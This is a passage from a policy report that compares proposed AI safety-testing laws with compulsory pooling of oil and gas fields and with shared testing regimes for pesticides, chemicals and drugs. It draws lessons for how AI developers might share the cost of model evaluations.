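| EU AI Act | By the developer; the Commission can run its own | The Commission | One model at a time, on the EU market | In force |
| California SB 53 | By the developer | The state and the public; rivals see an anonymous yearly summary | None | In force |
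| New York RAISE Act | By the developer | The state and the public | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits | The state and the public | None | Approved |
| China's generative AI rules | By the developer, to a common standard | The internet regulator | One service at a time, before or after launch | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | By the Energy Department | The Energy Department | Only for developers that do not take part | Not passed |
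| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Homeland Security | One company at a time, after an incident | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The government and the public | Emergency orders over development or release | In House committees; under revision |
| MONITOR Act | By independent verifiers | The verifiers and the regulator | No release without approval | Introduced |
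| SAFE AI Act | By government evaluators inside companies | The government | Blocks on release; limits on the pace of all developers | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | By a new federal department | The department | A halt for every developer above a threshold | In committee |
| OpenAI's blueprint | By CAISI, with a deadline | CAISI and the public | None | Company proposal |
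| Anthropic's draft | By the developer and outside evaluators | The Commerce Department and the public | One model at a time, by court order | Company proposal |

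## How does oil and gas law bring unwilling owners into a shared operation?

Most of the AI laws and bills described so far rely on penalties or on powers to block a release. In most American states that produce much oil or gas, by contrast, a state commission can bring an unwilling owner into a shared drilling project. The commission takes away the owner's veto, lets the neighbours drill, and sets the terms on which the owner shares the costs and proceeds, without fining the owner for refusing.

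### The rule of capture

Unlike coal, oil and gas can move through porous rock. When a well lowers the pressure around it, oil and gas flow towards it from neighbouring land. If two farms lie over the same reservoir, a well on one can drain oil and gas from under both.

Nineteenth-century courts compared oil that crossed a property boundary underground to a wild animal, which belongs to whoever catches it. Under the rule of capture, landowners own whatever comes up their wells, even if someone can prove that part of it came from under the land next door. Kramer, in *Unitization*, quotes the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 1889 explanation that once a neighbour's well has tapped your gas, "it is no longer yours, but his". A landowner losing oil this way could not claim damages and, in the words of another Pennsylvania opinion from 1907, could only "go and do likewise" by drilling a well.

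Suppose four wells could efficiently drain the reservoir under the two farms. Each farmer knows that the neighbour may extract any oil left in the ground, so each drills several wells along the boundary and pumps as fast as possible. Together they might pay for ten wells when four would have been enough. They may also recover less oil, because pressure in the reservoir pushes oil towards the wells. Fast, uncoordinated pumping uses up that pressure early and leaves behind oil that slower pumping would have recovered.

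The rule even protected people who threw gas away. In *Hague v. Wheeler* (1893), three owners had wells into the same gas supply, but one of them had no buyer and let his gas blow into the air. The others sued and lost. In 1903, however, Kentucky's Court of Appeals held that an owner may not deliberately waste a common supply to injure a neighbour. The company in that case had used 90 million cubic feet of gas to make $12 worth of lampblack, a kind of soot. Few courts followed Kentucky, and legislatures made most of the changes to the rule.

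### Correlative rights

Legislatures instead adopted the doctrine of correlative rights, which limits each owner's right to the oil in a reservoir by the rights of the other owners above it. Owners may not waste the common supply or take an undue proportion of it. In return, they get some protection against neighbours doing the same.

Wyoming's statute defines correlative rights as each owner's opportunity to produce a "just and equitable share" of the pool, as far as practicable without waste. Kramer points out that this is only an opportunity. An owner with a tenth of a reservoir is not guaranteed a tenth of the oil, but can object if a neighbour's wells are placed or run in a way that makes that tenth impossible to get.

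Under the rule of capture, an owner who would not join a shared project was simply a competitor. But if owners have duties to one another, as this doctrine holds, the state has a reason to step in when an owner's refusal makes everybody's oil more expensive or leaves some of it in the ground.

### Pooling and unitisation

States began by limiting how many wells people could drill. Wyoming, for example, allows one oil well on each 40-acre tract. These spacing rules slow the race to drill, but they also create a new kind of holdout. If one person owns 10 of the 40 acres and another owns the remaining 30, neither has enough land for a permit, so each can stop the other from drilling.

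Compulsory pooling combines separately owned tracts into one drilling unit, including tracts whose owners object. A pooled unit traditionally had a single well, but modern units can have many more. In Arkansas's Fayetteville Shale, a 640-acre unit can have up to 16.

Unitisation is more ambitious. The owners or the state combine a whole reservoir, or a large part of it, into one project under one operator. The operator can then close some wells and pump water or gas down others to keep up the pressure and drive oil towards the remaining wells. An owner whose well takes in water produces no oil, so the owners have to divide the total by a formula rather than each keep what comes up on their own land.

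Most producing states have compulsory pooling laws. Kramer wrote in 2015 that every major producing state except Pennsylvania and Texas also had a procedure for compulsory unitisation.

### A pooling order from petition to appeal

A Mississippi dispute shows how an order works. In the Gwinville gas field, state rules required at least 320 acres for each gas well. In 1948 the Superior Oil Company completed wells on two units of that size. More than 100 companies and landowners had interests in the units. Nearly all accepted a share of the gas in proportion to their acreage, but five mineral owners refused the money.

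Their leases did not let Superior combine their land with anyone else's, and the leases were about to run out. Three of the five had told Superior they would sign a pooling agreement if it met certain conditions, and later suggested a payment of $500 an acre. Superior never accepted. On 1 May 1950 it petitioned the State Oil and Gas Board to pool the land without their agreement.

Superior wanted an emergency order because one lease would expire on 8 May. The board denied that request on 6 May, but the main petition went ahead. The statute required notice to the owners and a hearing before any pooling order. At the hearing in July, Superior called four witnesses and the objectors called none. A geologist testified that gas lay under all of both units and that the two existing wells would drain it adequately.

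The board then had to make findings on waste. It had already determined that one well could efficiently drain 320 acres, which made any second well on the same unit unnecessary. It found that pooling would prevent waste and avoid unnecessary drilling, and on 20 September it ordered all the owners into the units.

The gas was divided by surface area, so someone who owned all the minerals under 32 of the 320 acres would be credited with 10 percent of it, wherever the well stood. Most states divide pooled units this way, on the assumption that the rock is much the same throughout. The statute allowed Superior to charge the objectors their part of its actual, reasonable costs, but they would owe nothing if a well failed.

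The objectors appealed, and a county court overturned the order because the board had never held a hearing to establish the two units. The Mississippi Supreme Court reinstated the order in *Superior Oil Co. v. Foote* (1952), two years after Superior's petition. The justices held that the board had repeatedly approved the units by granting permits and setting monthly production limits.

Justice Lee argued in dissent that the pooling order could not prevent waste or an unnecessary well, because the wells had been running since 1948 and "All that remained was to read the meters and collect." He was right that the order mainly decided who got paid. But if the board could pool land only before drilling, owners could avoid pooling by holding out until a well was finished, and companies would hesitate to drill until everyone had signed.

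### Paying in or declining

Owners can't keep their minerals out of a pooled unit, but they usually have some choice about how to take part. *Forced Pooling*, a 2024 law review article by Lynch that attacks the practice, groups state laws by how they treat owners who won't pay their share of drilling costs in advance.

In a "free ride" state, the operator recovers the owner's part of the costs from the owner's share of production, and absorbs the loss if that share doesn't cover them. A "risk penalty" state lets the operator recover more than the actual cost, to reward whoever put up the money. In Colorado, the operator can recover 200 percent of many costs. Other states give the owner several options, which might include selling the mineral interest at a price the state agency considers reasonable.

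Suppose someone owns 40 acres of a 640-acre unit, a share of 6.25 percent. The well costs $8 million, so the owner's part is $500,000. If the owner declines to pay, the operator keeps the owner's share of production until it has recovered 200 percent of that amount, or $1 million. The table shows what the owner gains or loses, with a free-ride state for comparison. It leaves out royalties, interest and running costs, and applies the 200 percent charge to the whole cost of the well.

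| The unit earns | Owner's 6.25 percent | Owner pays in | Owner declines, 200 percent charge | Owner declines, free ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1.25 million | Gains $750,000 | Gains $250,000 | Gains $750,000 |
| $4 million | $250,000 | Loses $250,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

In the free-ride state, declining is never worse than paying, so every owner would sensibly wait for somebody else to put up the money, which is the free-rider problem again. The 200 percent charge can make declining worse than paying. If these are the only two possible results, an owner who cares only about the average outcome should pay in when the chance of the good result is above one in three, and decline when it is lower.

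The extra $500,000 goes to the participants who advanced the owner's costs. If the well disappoints, they get back only $250,000 of the $500,000 they advanced. If the good result has a one-in-three chance, their gains and losses balance out on average. But Lynch argues that modern drilling has made dry holes very rare in some areas, while states still impose a charge designed for a riskier industry. If the good result has a 90 percent chance, the participants make an average of $425,000 on each $500,000 they advance for a reluctant owner, which is hard to justify as payment for risk.

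Nebraska charges 500 percent for wells at least 6,500 feet deep. At that rate, the owner in the example would get nothing until the unit had earned $40 million.

An owner can avoid the charge by paying in, but many landowners don't have $500,000, and many sign a lease instead. According to Lynch, company agents often tell owners to sign promptly or face a pooling order, and few owners hire a lawyer to find out what the order would involve. The terms of a pooling order therefore affect even owners who never receive one, because if the terms are harsh, an oil company can offer a poor lease and still expect a signature. Unless the state makes the compulsory terms reasonably generous, owners who lose their veto also lose most of their bargaining power.

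### Voting on a whole reservoir

States are more cautious about unitisation because it affects many more people and replaces operations that may already be making money. Most require a minimum level of consent before the commission can act.

Oklahoma passed the first comprehensive compulsory unitisation law in 1945, after two failed attempts. Lessees, usually oil companies, could start the process if they held at least 50 percent of the proposed area. Landowners who had not leased their minerals counted as lessees, but people who received only royalties had no vote. The petitioners had to submit a full plan, including a formula for dividing the oil.

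The Oklahoma Corporation Commission then gave notice and held a hearing. Before it could approve a unit, it had to find that:

- joint operation was reasonably necessary for a method, such as flooding the reservoir with water, that would substantially increase the total amount of oil recovered;
- the method was feasible, would prevent waste and would probably produce substantially more oil;
- the extra cost would not exceed the value of the extra oil;
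- the change would benefit the owners generally.

Even then, a minority could stop the unit. If lessees of 15 percent or more of the area filed a written protest within 60 days of the order, the commission had to cancel it. In a field of 1,000 acres, lessees of 150 acres could end a process begun by lessees of 500. Protesters did not have to give a reason, and a company that had signed the original petition could join them.

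This blocking minority brought back the holdout problem in a milder form. An owner with 2 percent of the field could no longer stop everyone else, but a company with 15 percent could, and it could demand a better share in return for not blocking the plan. But a plan that cheated a large group of lessees would probably fail.

Montana requires consent from 70 percent of the owners who bear costs and 60 percent of those who don't, so royalty owners also have a say. Kramer notes that Alaska and Washington set no minimum level of consent.

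Broad support among owners cannot replace legal authority to compel the rest. In the late 1940s, 97 percent of the cost-bearing owners and 75 percent of the royalty owners in a field of about 5,000 acres in Arkansas ratified a joint plan. The state commission imposed it on a landowner who had refused, but the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled in *Dobson v. Arkansas Oil & Gas Commission* (1950) that the commission's general power to prevent waste did not allow it to do so. The legislature gave the commission that power the following year.

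#### Dividing the oil

A reservoir may hold a lot of oil at one end and almost none at the other, so dividing production by surface area would be unfair. Owners usually negotiate a formula that combines several factors, and commissions tend to accept one that the required majority has approved. The negotiations can be slow even when the law allows unwilling owners to be compelled. In one Wyoming case, the companies bargained for more than three years before enough of them consented.

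The first big test of Oklahoma's law, the West Cement Medrano Unit, covered about 3,700 acres, 72 separately owned tracts and several hundred royalty owners. On one tract, the Gulf Oil Corporation had assigned the Palmer Oil Corporation its rights down to 6,000 feet and kept the deeper rights. The oil-bearing sand extended above and below that depth. Palmer had a well in the upper part, but Gulf had none in the lower part and could not drill one under the plan.

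The commission based the two companies' shares on how much of the sand lay above and below 6,000 feet. Palmer said the sand was 108 feet thick, which the other companies disputed, and the commission settled on 96 feet after hearing the experts. It gave Palmer about 5.5 percent of the whole unit's output and Gulf about 2.2 percent. Palmer objected that Gulf should get nothing from a well that Palmer had drilled, which would have been correct under the rule of capture.

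### Why the courts upheld compulsion

In *Ohio Oil Co. v. Indiana* (1900), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that barred drillers from letting natural gas escape into the air for more than two days after they found it. The Court reasoned that all the landowners above the gas shared a common supply, so one owner's waste could destroy what the others had. A state could therefore prevent waste and secure "a just distribution". According to Kramer, the Court treated the law as a regulation of property rather than a taking, which would have required compensation.

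That law stopped people from wasting gas but did not make anyone share a well. Compulsory sharing reached the courts in a case over much less money. Russell Patterson owned a one-sixteenth interest in the minerals under an Oklahoma tract where two companies had drilled an oil well. Under a 1935 statute, the state drew a ten-acre unit centered on the well, with 6¼ acres on Patterson's tract and 3¾ acres on the tract next door. Royalty owners on both tracts had to share the royalties in proportion to their acreage in the unit.

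Patterson sued for the $988.68 he would have received if the proceeds from his tract had not been shared with other owners. The companies offered $824.32, and later another $47.68 for oil produced before the order, which left $116.68 in dispute. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against him in *Patterson v. Stanolind Oil & Gas Co.* (1938). It held that the state could use its police power, its general authority to regulate for the public good, to protect correlative rights by distributing the oil among the owners above a common source.

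Patterson then appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which dismissed his appeal in *Patterson v. Stanolind Oil & Gas Co.* (1939) because earlier cases, including *Ohio Oil*, had already settled the constitutional questions. The evidence was not in the record, so the justices assumed, as the state court had, that one pool lay under both tracts. They did not say what would follow if the neighbour's land had contributed no oil.

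Unitisation met more resistance in court. In *Palmer Oil Corp. v. Phillips Petroleum Co.* (1951), the Oklahoma Supreme Court approved the West Cement Medrano Unit by five votes to four. The objectors said that the 50 percent rule let private companies exercise the state's power over their competitors. The majority replied that the companies could only petition for a unit, and the commission decided whether to create it. It compared the rule to a federal law that applied to a tobacco market only if two-thirds of voting growers approved it.

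The majority also thought it was not arbitrary to deny royalty owners a vote, because they depended on the lessees' success, knew less about the engineering, and could still appeal against the commission's order. This reasoning is a little too optimistic, because a lessee might favour a plan that helped its leases elsewhere in the field at a particular landowner's expense. But the legislature could have imposed unitisation without any vote, so the court thought the legislature could also choose who voted.

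Justice Welch, for the dissenters, objected to the 15 percent veto, asking why a small group of companies could cancel a unit for no reason if it was necessary to conserve oil. He also pointed out that some owners would probably receive less under the plan than their own land could have earned, which he considered a taking of private property for other people's private gain. The majority left the veto's validity undecided because nobody had used it.

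Welch's first argument identifies a real inconsistency, but it would have been an odd reason to strike down the law, because the veto protected dissatisfied companies and Oklahoma could have answered him by abolishing it. His second argument is more serious. The commission had to find a general benefit, but it could do so even if someone lost. The objectors' main protection was the requirement that the formula be fair, and judges largely deferred to the commission on fairness. They presumed its order valid and would overturn it only if it went against the clear weight of the evidence.

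Pooling was less controversial. By 1952 at least 12 states had compulsory pooling laws, and every court that had ruled on one had upheld it, according to the Mississippi Supreme Court.

### What happens without compulsion

Owners often don't agree to joint operation voluntarily, even when it would produce more oil at lower cost. The economists Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap studied why in *Oil Field Unitization* (1985). In the negotiations they examined, reaching an agreement commonly took four to nine years, and some owners still stayed out.

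Unequal information was a large part of the problem. A company that has drilled on its lease knows more about the oil there than its neighbours do. It may believe it deserves 12 percent of the field, but the others have good reason to distrust that estimate, since every company would like to exaggerate. They may agree only on facts that anyone can check, such as the number of wells or past production. If a formula based on those facts gives the company 8 percent, the company will do better by staying out. Agreement was easier before drilling started, when nobody knew which leases were best, or near the end of a field's life, when there was less left to argue about.

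Companies still disagree when they are compelled to join, as the dispute over 12 feet of sand showed. But a commission can hear the evidence, choose a figure and let the project begin, while in a voluntary negotiation any company that dislikes the figure can refuse to take part.

Texas, unlike Oklahoma, still had no compulsory unitisation in 2015. It has had a compulsory pooling law since 1965, but operators rarely used it until recently. In a companion 1985 article, Libecap and Wiggins reported that field-wide units produced 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil in 1975 but only 20 percent of Texas's.

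The comparison supports compulsion, but not conclusively. The two states' fields differ in size, age and number of owners, and any of these could affect how easily companies reach agreement. Thirty years after Oklahoma passed its first unitisation law, most of its oil still came from outside such units. This may partly reflect the limits of compulsion there, since both the 1945 act and its later replacement required a minimum level of consent from the owners. Texas became one of the world's great oil regions without the power to compel unitisation, so the case for compulsion rests on reducing waste and cost, not on helping an industry grow.

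### Is forced pooling an unconstitutional taking?

Lynch, who teaches law at the University of Denver, thinks the old cases no longer hold. He writes on behalf of owners who want their oil and gas left in the ground because of climate change or pollution near their homes. He is generally sceptical of the Supreme Court's recent enthusiasm for property rights, and he acknowledges the irony of wanting to use it against the oil industry.

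Lynch relies on two recent decisions in which the US Supreme Court found automatic takings. *Horne* concerned a government scheme that took part of raisin growers' crops, and *Cedar Point* concerned a rule that let union organisers onto private land. In Lynch's view, forced pooling combines the two, because it lets a company enter an owner's property and carry the minerals away. He adds that the owner often doesn't receive fair compensation, especially where a risk charge can take the owner's entire share.

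The traditional reply is that an owner above a common reservoir never had an exclusive right to the oil. Without pooling, a neighbour could drain it without paying. Pooling gives the owner a share of oil they might otherwise have lost, and in exchange removes their power to obstruct others with equal rights in the reservoir. This is a strong answer for a conventional field, where an owner who wants the oil left alone cannot keep it in the ground just by refusing to drill.

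But the answer depends on whether the oil can move. Much American production comes from shale and other tight rock, where oil and gas stay in place until someone fractures the rock around them. Lynch argues that such minerals are more like coal. If a neighbour can't drain them, owners don't need to race to extract them and have no common pool to share.

An Ohio example from Kramer, who supports compulsory unitisation, shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. An operator wants to drill four horizontal wells, each about a mile long, in a unit of just under 600 acres with more than 100 owners. Wells must stay 500 feet from lease lines, so the tracts of owners who refuse to join block three of the four. Their refusal could harm willing neighbours by leaving their gas stranded. But the operator is in a similar position to a railway company that needs every plot along a route, and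 governments usually deal with that by making the company buy the land at a fair price.

Fractured wells can also drain some gas from across a boundary. In *Coastal Oil & Gas Corp. v. Garza Energy Trust* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court rejected the argument that fracturing should be exempt from the rule of capture because it is an artificial method. So the traditional reply is still somewhat persuasive near a property line, but much less so for an owner half a mile from the nearest well.

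Courts have not accepted Lynch's theory. Federal judges in Ohio rejected a takings challenge in 2018 and again on appeal in 2019, and a federal court in Colorado avoided deciding a similar case. Even if an owner won, drilling might still go ahead, because the Constitution allows takings for public use with just compensation and a state could respond by paying objectors more. A larger share or a lower risk charge would satisfy owners who are holding out for a better price, like those in Mississippi, but not owners who object to drilling itself.

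### What the scheme needs in order to work

Compulsory pooling and unitisation depend on four conditions, which oil fields meet unusually well.

- **A bounded resource.** The commission has to know where the reservoir ends, because the boundary determines who belongs in the unit and what counts as half of it. Oklahoma's law limited each unit to a single common source of supply that drilling had "reasonably defined". Palmer and its allies argued that breaks in the rock divided the Medrano sand into separate pools. The experts disagreed, and the commission found that oil and pressure could still move across the breaks.
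- **Known owners.** Land records show whom to notify, whose votes to count and whom to pay. The records need not be perfect. The Mississippi board pooled the Gwinville land while some of the owners were disputing the leases in court, and left it to the judges to decide who owned what.
- **Measurable shares.** The commission needs a formula that it can apply and defend, whether it uses acres or feet of sand. Kramer found only one case in which a court had overturned a unitisation order because the formula was unfair. In that case, from Arkansas in 1991, the plan had separate formulas for two stages of production and did not make clear which expenses belonged to which stage.
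- **A gain to divide.** Joint operation has to produce enough extra oil, or save enough money, to cover its costs. The commission can then compensate an objector out of the project's own proceeds. If the owners would earn more in total by working separately, no formula could leave all of them at least as well off as before.

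## When do regulators make competitors test together or share safety data?

A safety test mostly creates costs, whereas an oil field produces income that a state commission can divide among the owners. Each company would rather a competitor paid for the test. Regulators of pesticides, chemicals, medicines and electricity have all faced this problem, and some have solved it much better than others.

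### Data call-ins for pesticides

Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). A new pesticide needs more than 100 tests and studies, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues* (2005).

Several companies often sell the same active ingredient. If EPA decides it needs more data to keep an ingredient on the market, it sends a "data call-in" to every company with a registration. It might need more data because scientific standards have risen, or because new evidence suggests the chemical harms farm workers.

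The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* gives each company 90 days to show that it is taking steps to get the required data. The law compels companies to produce the data, but each can choose to pay for a study alone or agree with others to share the cost. One good study of a chemical serves every company that sells it, so few have a reason to pay for a second.

Companies that choose to share must tell EPA within the 90 days. If they haven't settled the terms 60 days later, any of them can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision is final, and courts can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. Everyone who contributes can examine the data and rely on it.

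A company that ignores the call-in, refuses to arbitrate or will not pay its share can lose the right to sell the product. EPA sends it a notice of intent to suspend its registration, and the suspension takes effect after 30 days unless the company complies or asks for a hearing. The hearing covers only whether the company did what the law required and what happens to its existing stock, so the company cannot use it to dispute whether the data are necessary. EPA must lift the suspension once the company complies fully. EPA's *Notice of Intent To Suspend Certain Pesticide Registrations* (2013) announced two such notices to companies that had not responded properly to a call-in.

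Trade secrets obstruct data sharing less than one might expect, because the studies concern a chemical's hazards, not how to make it. Since 1978 EPA has been able to disclose health, safety and environmental data even if a company considers them secret, but it generally may not reveal manufacturing processes. Bergeson and Hutton say the clause on joint studies also works as a limited exception to antitrust law. When they wrote, no court had ruled on how far the exception went, and company lawyers were careful not to rely on it too heavily.

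#### Splitting the bill

FIFRA does not specify how companies should divide the cost of a study, for example when three companies sell the pesticide and the study costs $6 million.

| Company's share of the market | Pays under equal division | Pays under division by market share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | $2 million | $3.6 million |
| 30 percent | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| 10 percent | $2 million | $0.6 million |

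Equal division costs the smallest company an extra $1.4 million. If it expects to earn only $1.5 million more from the pesticide, it will give up its registration rather than pay $2 million. The other two would then pay $3 million each. The largest company would still pay less than $3.6 million and would have one fewer competitor, so it has good reason to argue for equal shares. Its best argument is that all three companies are paying for the same thing, permission to keep selling.

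Arbitrators have used both methods. In 2004 and 2005 EPA requested more studies of the weedkiller atrazine. Syngenta, the main producer of the earlier data, did the work alone and asked other sellers to contribute afterwards. In the dispute behind the Sixth Circuit's *Drexel Chemical Company v. Albaugh, Inc* (2016), arbitrators divided the cost by market share and told a smaller seller, Drexel, to pay $2,393,662 for the studies from both requests. They counted Drexel's own 6.2 percent of the market and the 1.8 percent belonging to a distributor that used Drexel's registration.

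Another panel chose almost equal shares in a dispute over malathion, an insecticide. Griffin wanted to sell malathion and relied on 118 studies that Cheminova had already given EPA. Griffin argued that it should pay less because its market share was smaller. The panel instead based the shares on each company's opportunity to compete, and ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia confirmed the award in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002).

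The malathion dispute involved existing data, which fall under slightly different FIFRA rules from a call-in. A company that registers a new active ingredient can usually stop others from relying on its data for ten years. After that, a newcomer can use the data without permission, but must offer to pay for any data less than 15 years old.

Some data owners have asked for more than a share of the testing costs. In the early 1980s, PPG relied on data from Stauffer, another chemical company, and reached the market five years sooner than it could have with its own tests. Arbitrators valued this head start at about $14 million, while half the cost of the tests was about $1.5 million. They awarded Stauffer half the testing cost plus 15 cents for every pound PPG sold from 1983 to 1992, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical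 Co.* (1986).

A 1986 law review note, *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, argues that these arbitrators were wrong because Congress wanted to help new competitors enter the market. That seems right for safety data, because if newcomers must pay for the time they save, the original company regains much of the advantage that data sharing was supposed to remove. This matters less for call-ins because, as Bergeson and Hutton explain, that part of the law is about sharing the cost of new data, which leaves little room for claims about competitive benefit.

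#### How well the scheme has worked

Congress first had EPA set the payments. Under a 1972 law, the agency held hearings when companies disagreed, and the resulting lawsuits delayed registrations for years. In 1978 Congress gave the job to arbitrators. The idea came from talks between large manufacturers and the smaller companies that wanted to use their data, according to the Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide*. The Court largely upheld compulsory data sharing in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

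Arbitration can still be slow. The malathion case took about 18 months and included 11 days of hearings with 16 witnesses. But a newcomer's registration does not have to wait for the result. Griffin began selling malathion in 1998, and the arbitrators did not settle the price of the data until 2001. Both sides also have a strong reason to take part. EPA must cancel the newcomer's registration if it refuses to arbitrate or pay, and the owner of the data loses its right to payment if it refuses to take part.

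FIFRA has been less successful at making a reluctant company supply data. AMVAC was the only manufacturer of the weedkiller DCPA, so nobody else had a reason to do the missing studies. EPA (2022) gave notice that it would suspend the product because AMVAC had not supplied all the data it had required more than nine years earlier. According to Agri Marketing, which calls such notices "very rarely used", the suspension began in August 2023 and ended that November, after AMVAC sent enough data.

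One of the late studies concerned the thyroid. AIHA (2024) reported that in August 2024 EPA ordered an emergency suspension of DCPA, its first for any pesticide in almost 40 years, because of effects on thyroid hormones linked to low birth weight and impaired brain development. The threat of suspension therefore works only if the agency is willing to carry it out. A group of companies that all preferred not to know what the studies would show could probably have stalled in the same way.

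#### A call-in for AI models

A regulator could send AI developers a similar demand. For example, it could give each developer 90 days to arrange a study of how much its best model helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

However, atrazine is the same chemical whoever sells it, while a test of Claude reveals little about Gemini. AI developers could share the cost of designing a test, but they would still have to run it on every model. Suppose a good laboratory trial costs $5 million to design and $1 million to run on each model. Five developers working separately would spend $30 million in total. If they designed the trial together, they would spend $10 million, or $2 million each. They could also share a control group of volunteers who work without an AI model.

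Under the pesticide rules, EPA groups products with similar short-term toxicity into batches so that companies can share tests. If five products in a batch would each need six studies, the companies can do six studies instead of 30. An AI regulator could likewise let several companies rely on one set of tests if their products all use the same underlying model, though it would have to check that none of them had weakened the safeguards.

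Frontier developers would probably argue less about money than pesticide companies do, because $2 million is tiny compared with their other costs. They might argue about how to measure market share, since revenue, users and computing power would produce different shares. With only about five companies in the group, splitting the bill equally would avoid that argument at little cost.

### Joint registration of chemicals in Europe

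The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, covers most chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The company must register each substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before putting it on the market. A company that refuses to register a substance loses access to the large EU market for it.

Companies that register the same substance must submit their hazard data together, usually through one lead company. Before registering, a newcomer must ask whether anyone else has already registered the substance. Britain kept this system after leaving the EU, under the principle of "one substance, one registration", as HSE's *Legal provisions to avoid unnecessary testing* explains.

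Part of the purpose is to spare animals. Companies may test on vertebrates only as a last resort, and they may not repeat a vertebrate test that another company has already done. If a German manufacturer has a study on rats, a Polish importer that needs the same information must ask for access to it.

This rule would give the German company a veto if it could refuse to share. So if the two fail to agree despite the importer's best efforts, ECHA can let the importer refer to the study. The German company can then claim a share of the cost in a national court. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* covers these disputes and how companies can challenge the agency's decisions.

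The companies have to divide costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way, and if they can't agree on a method, each pays an equal share. But a company pays only for the information it needs for its own registration. Larger tonnages require more information, so a small importer may not have to pay for the most expensive studies.

REACH also restricts what competitors may tell one another while they work together. Article 25 (*Objectives and general rules*, 2015) limits sharing to technical data, especially about a substance's properties. Companies must not exchange information about production capacity, sales, imports or market shares. If they need to compare sensitive details, they can have an independent trustee do it for them.

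#### Opting out

A company can submit some or all of its information separately on any of three grounds:

- joint submission would be disproportionately expensive for it;
- joint submission would reveal commercially sensitive information and probably cause it substantial harm;
- it disagrees with the lead company about which information to submit.

A company that opts out must still register. According to the consultancy Denehurst's *REACH Opt-out dossiers*, it can support its registration with its own data, published literature, computer models or results for similar chemicals. It needs good reasons to opt out, and a newcomer should first offer a fair price for the existing data.

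The opt-out sensibly protects against a lead company that overcharges or chooses poor studies, but it can also undermine the purpose of sharing. Humane World for Animals' *REACH Revision* asks ECHA to make data sharing easier so that companies do not opt out and cause unnecessary animal tests.

The scheme operates on a large scale. ECHA's (2023) report on alternatives to animal testing covered 12,439 substances. That number doesn't show how many tests companies avoided by sharing data, which would require an estimate of what they would have done otherwise.

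#### What AI developers could borrow

Article 25 would be easy to adapt for AI. Developers could exchange methods and scores from hacking or biology tests, while a law forbade them to discuss prices, launch dates or plans for the next training run. That would remove much of the antitrust risk from shared testing. The third ground for opting out would also let a developer that thought the common test was badly designed submit better evidence of its own.

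An AI law should give developers access to one another's test methods, but it should not include the ban on repeating tests. Repeating most AI tests requires no animals and costs fairly little, and a second laboratory might catch an error that would otherwise affect every company relying on the first result.

### Shared safety programmes for drugs

Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for medicines too dangerous to sell in the ordinary way. The strictest programmes restrict how patients get the drug. For example, they may require doctors to have special training or allow only certified pharmacies to dispense it.

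When another company applied to sell a generic copy, the law required it and the brand-name company to use a "single, shared system" for these restrictions. A shared system is easier for pharmacists, who can learn one set of rules and use one database even if they dispense four versions of a drug.

But the companies had to negotiate the system themselves, and the law provided no arbitrator and no formula for the cost. They disagreed about design, decision-making and money, according to Citeline's *Shared REMS Systems Show Challenges Of Standardization*. FDLI's *Single Shared System Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2019) says shared systems are very difficult to achieve, "and in some cases impossible", and may be a reason for delays in generic drugs.

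Delay hurt only the generic company in these negotiations. Suppose a brand-name company earns an extra $20 million a month while it has no generic competitor. If it spends six months arguing about how to split the cost of a $4 million programme, it gains $120 million, while the generic company earns nothing. The 2007 law forbade companies to use safety restrictions to block or delay a competitor's approval, but it is hard to prove that a company is negotiating slowly on purpose.

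#### Waivers

The FDA could waive the requirement if the burden of a shared system outweighed its benefits, or if a patent or trade secret protected part of the brand's system and the generic company had tried and failed to get a licence. This gave the brand's secrets some protection without letting the brand use them to block competition indefinitely. Pink Sheet's *Waivers For Shared REMS Will Depend On Impact To Generics, Docs, Patients* reports that, under draft guidance published in 2018, the FDA could also grant a waiver on its own initiative and would consider the effect on generic competition.

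The FDA rarely used this power. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Explains Why it Waived a Shared REMS for Letairis Generics*, reported that the waiver for Letairis, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, was only the fourth the FDA had granted to generic competitors. Another was for Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug that people can misuse or overdose on. In its memo on that decision, the FDA treated the history of the talks between Xyrem's maker, Jazz, and its would-be competitors as the most important background. So a generic company generally had to spend time negotiating before it could show that the talks had failed.

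Not every brand-name company was obstructive. The company that got the waiver simply wanted a different method of distribution, and three other generic companies had joined the existing Letairis programme. FDA Law Blog's *In a Parallel Universe* inferred that the FDA did not think the restrictions were meant to keep competitors out.

The total cost of the delays is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* cites a 2014 estimate that misuse of restricted distribution cost the United States $5.4 billion a year. The generic drug industry sponsored that study, and the figure also covers other tactics, such as refusing to sell generic companies the samples they need for testing. Defenders reply that the programmes are rare and apply to drugs that could not otherwise be on the market.

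#### The CREATES Act

Congress loosened the requirement in December 2019 with the CREATES Act. A generic company can now use a separate system with comparable safety measures without asking for a waiver. The FDA can still require a shared system if nothing else would keep patients safe. The act also lets generic companies sue a brand-name company that refuses to sell them samples on reasonable terms.

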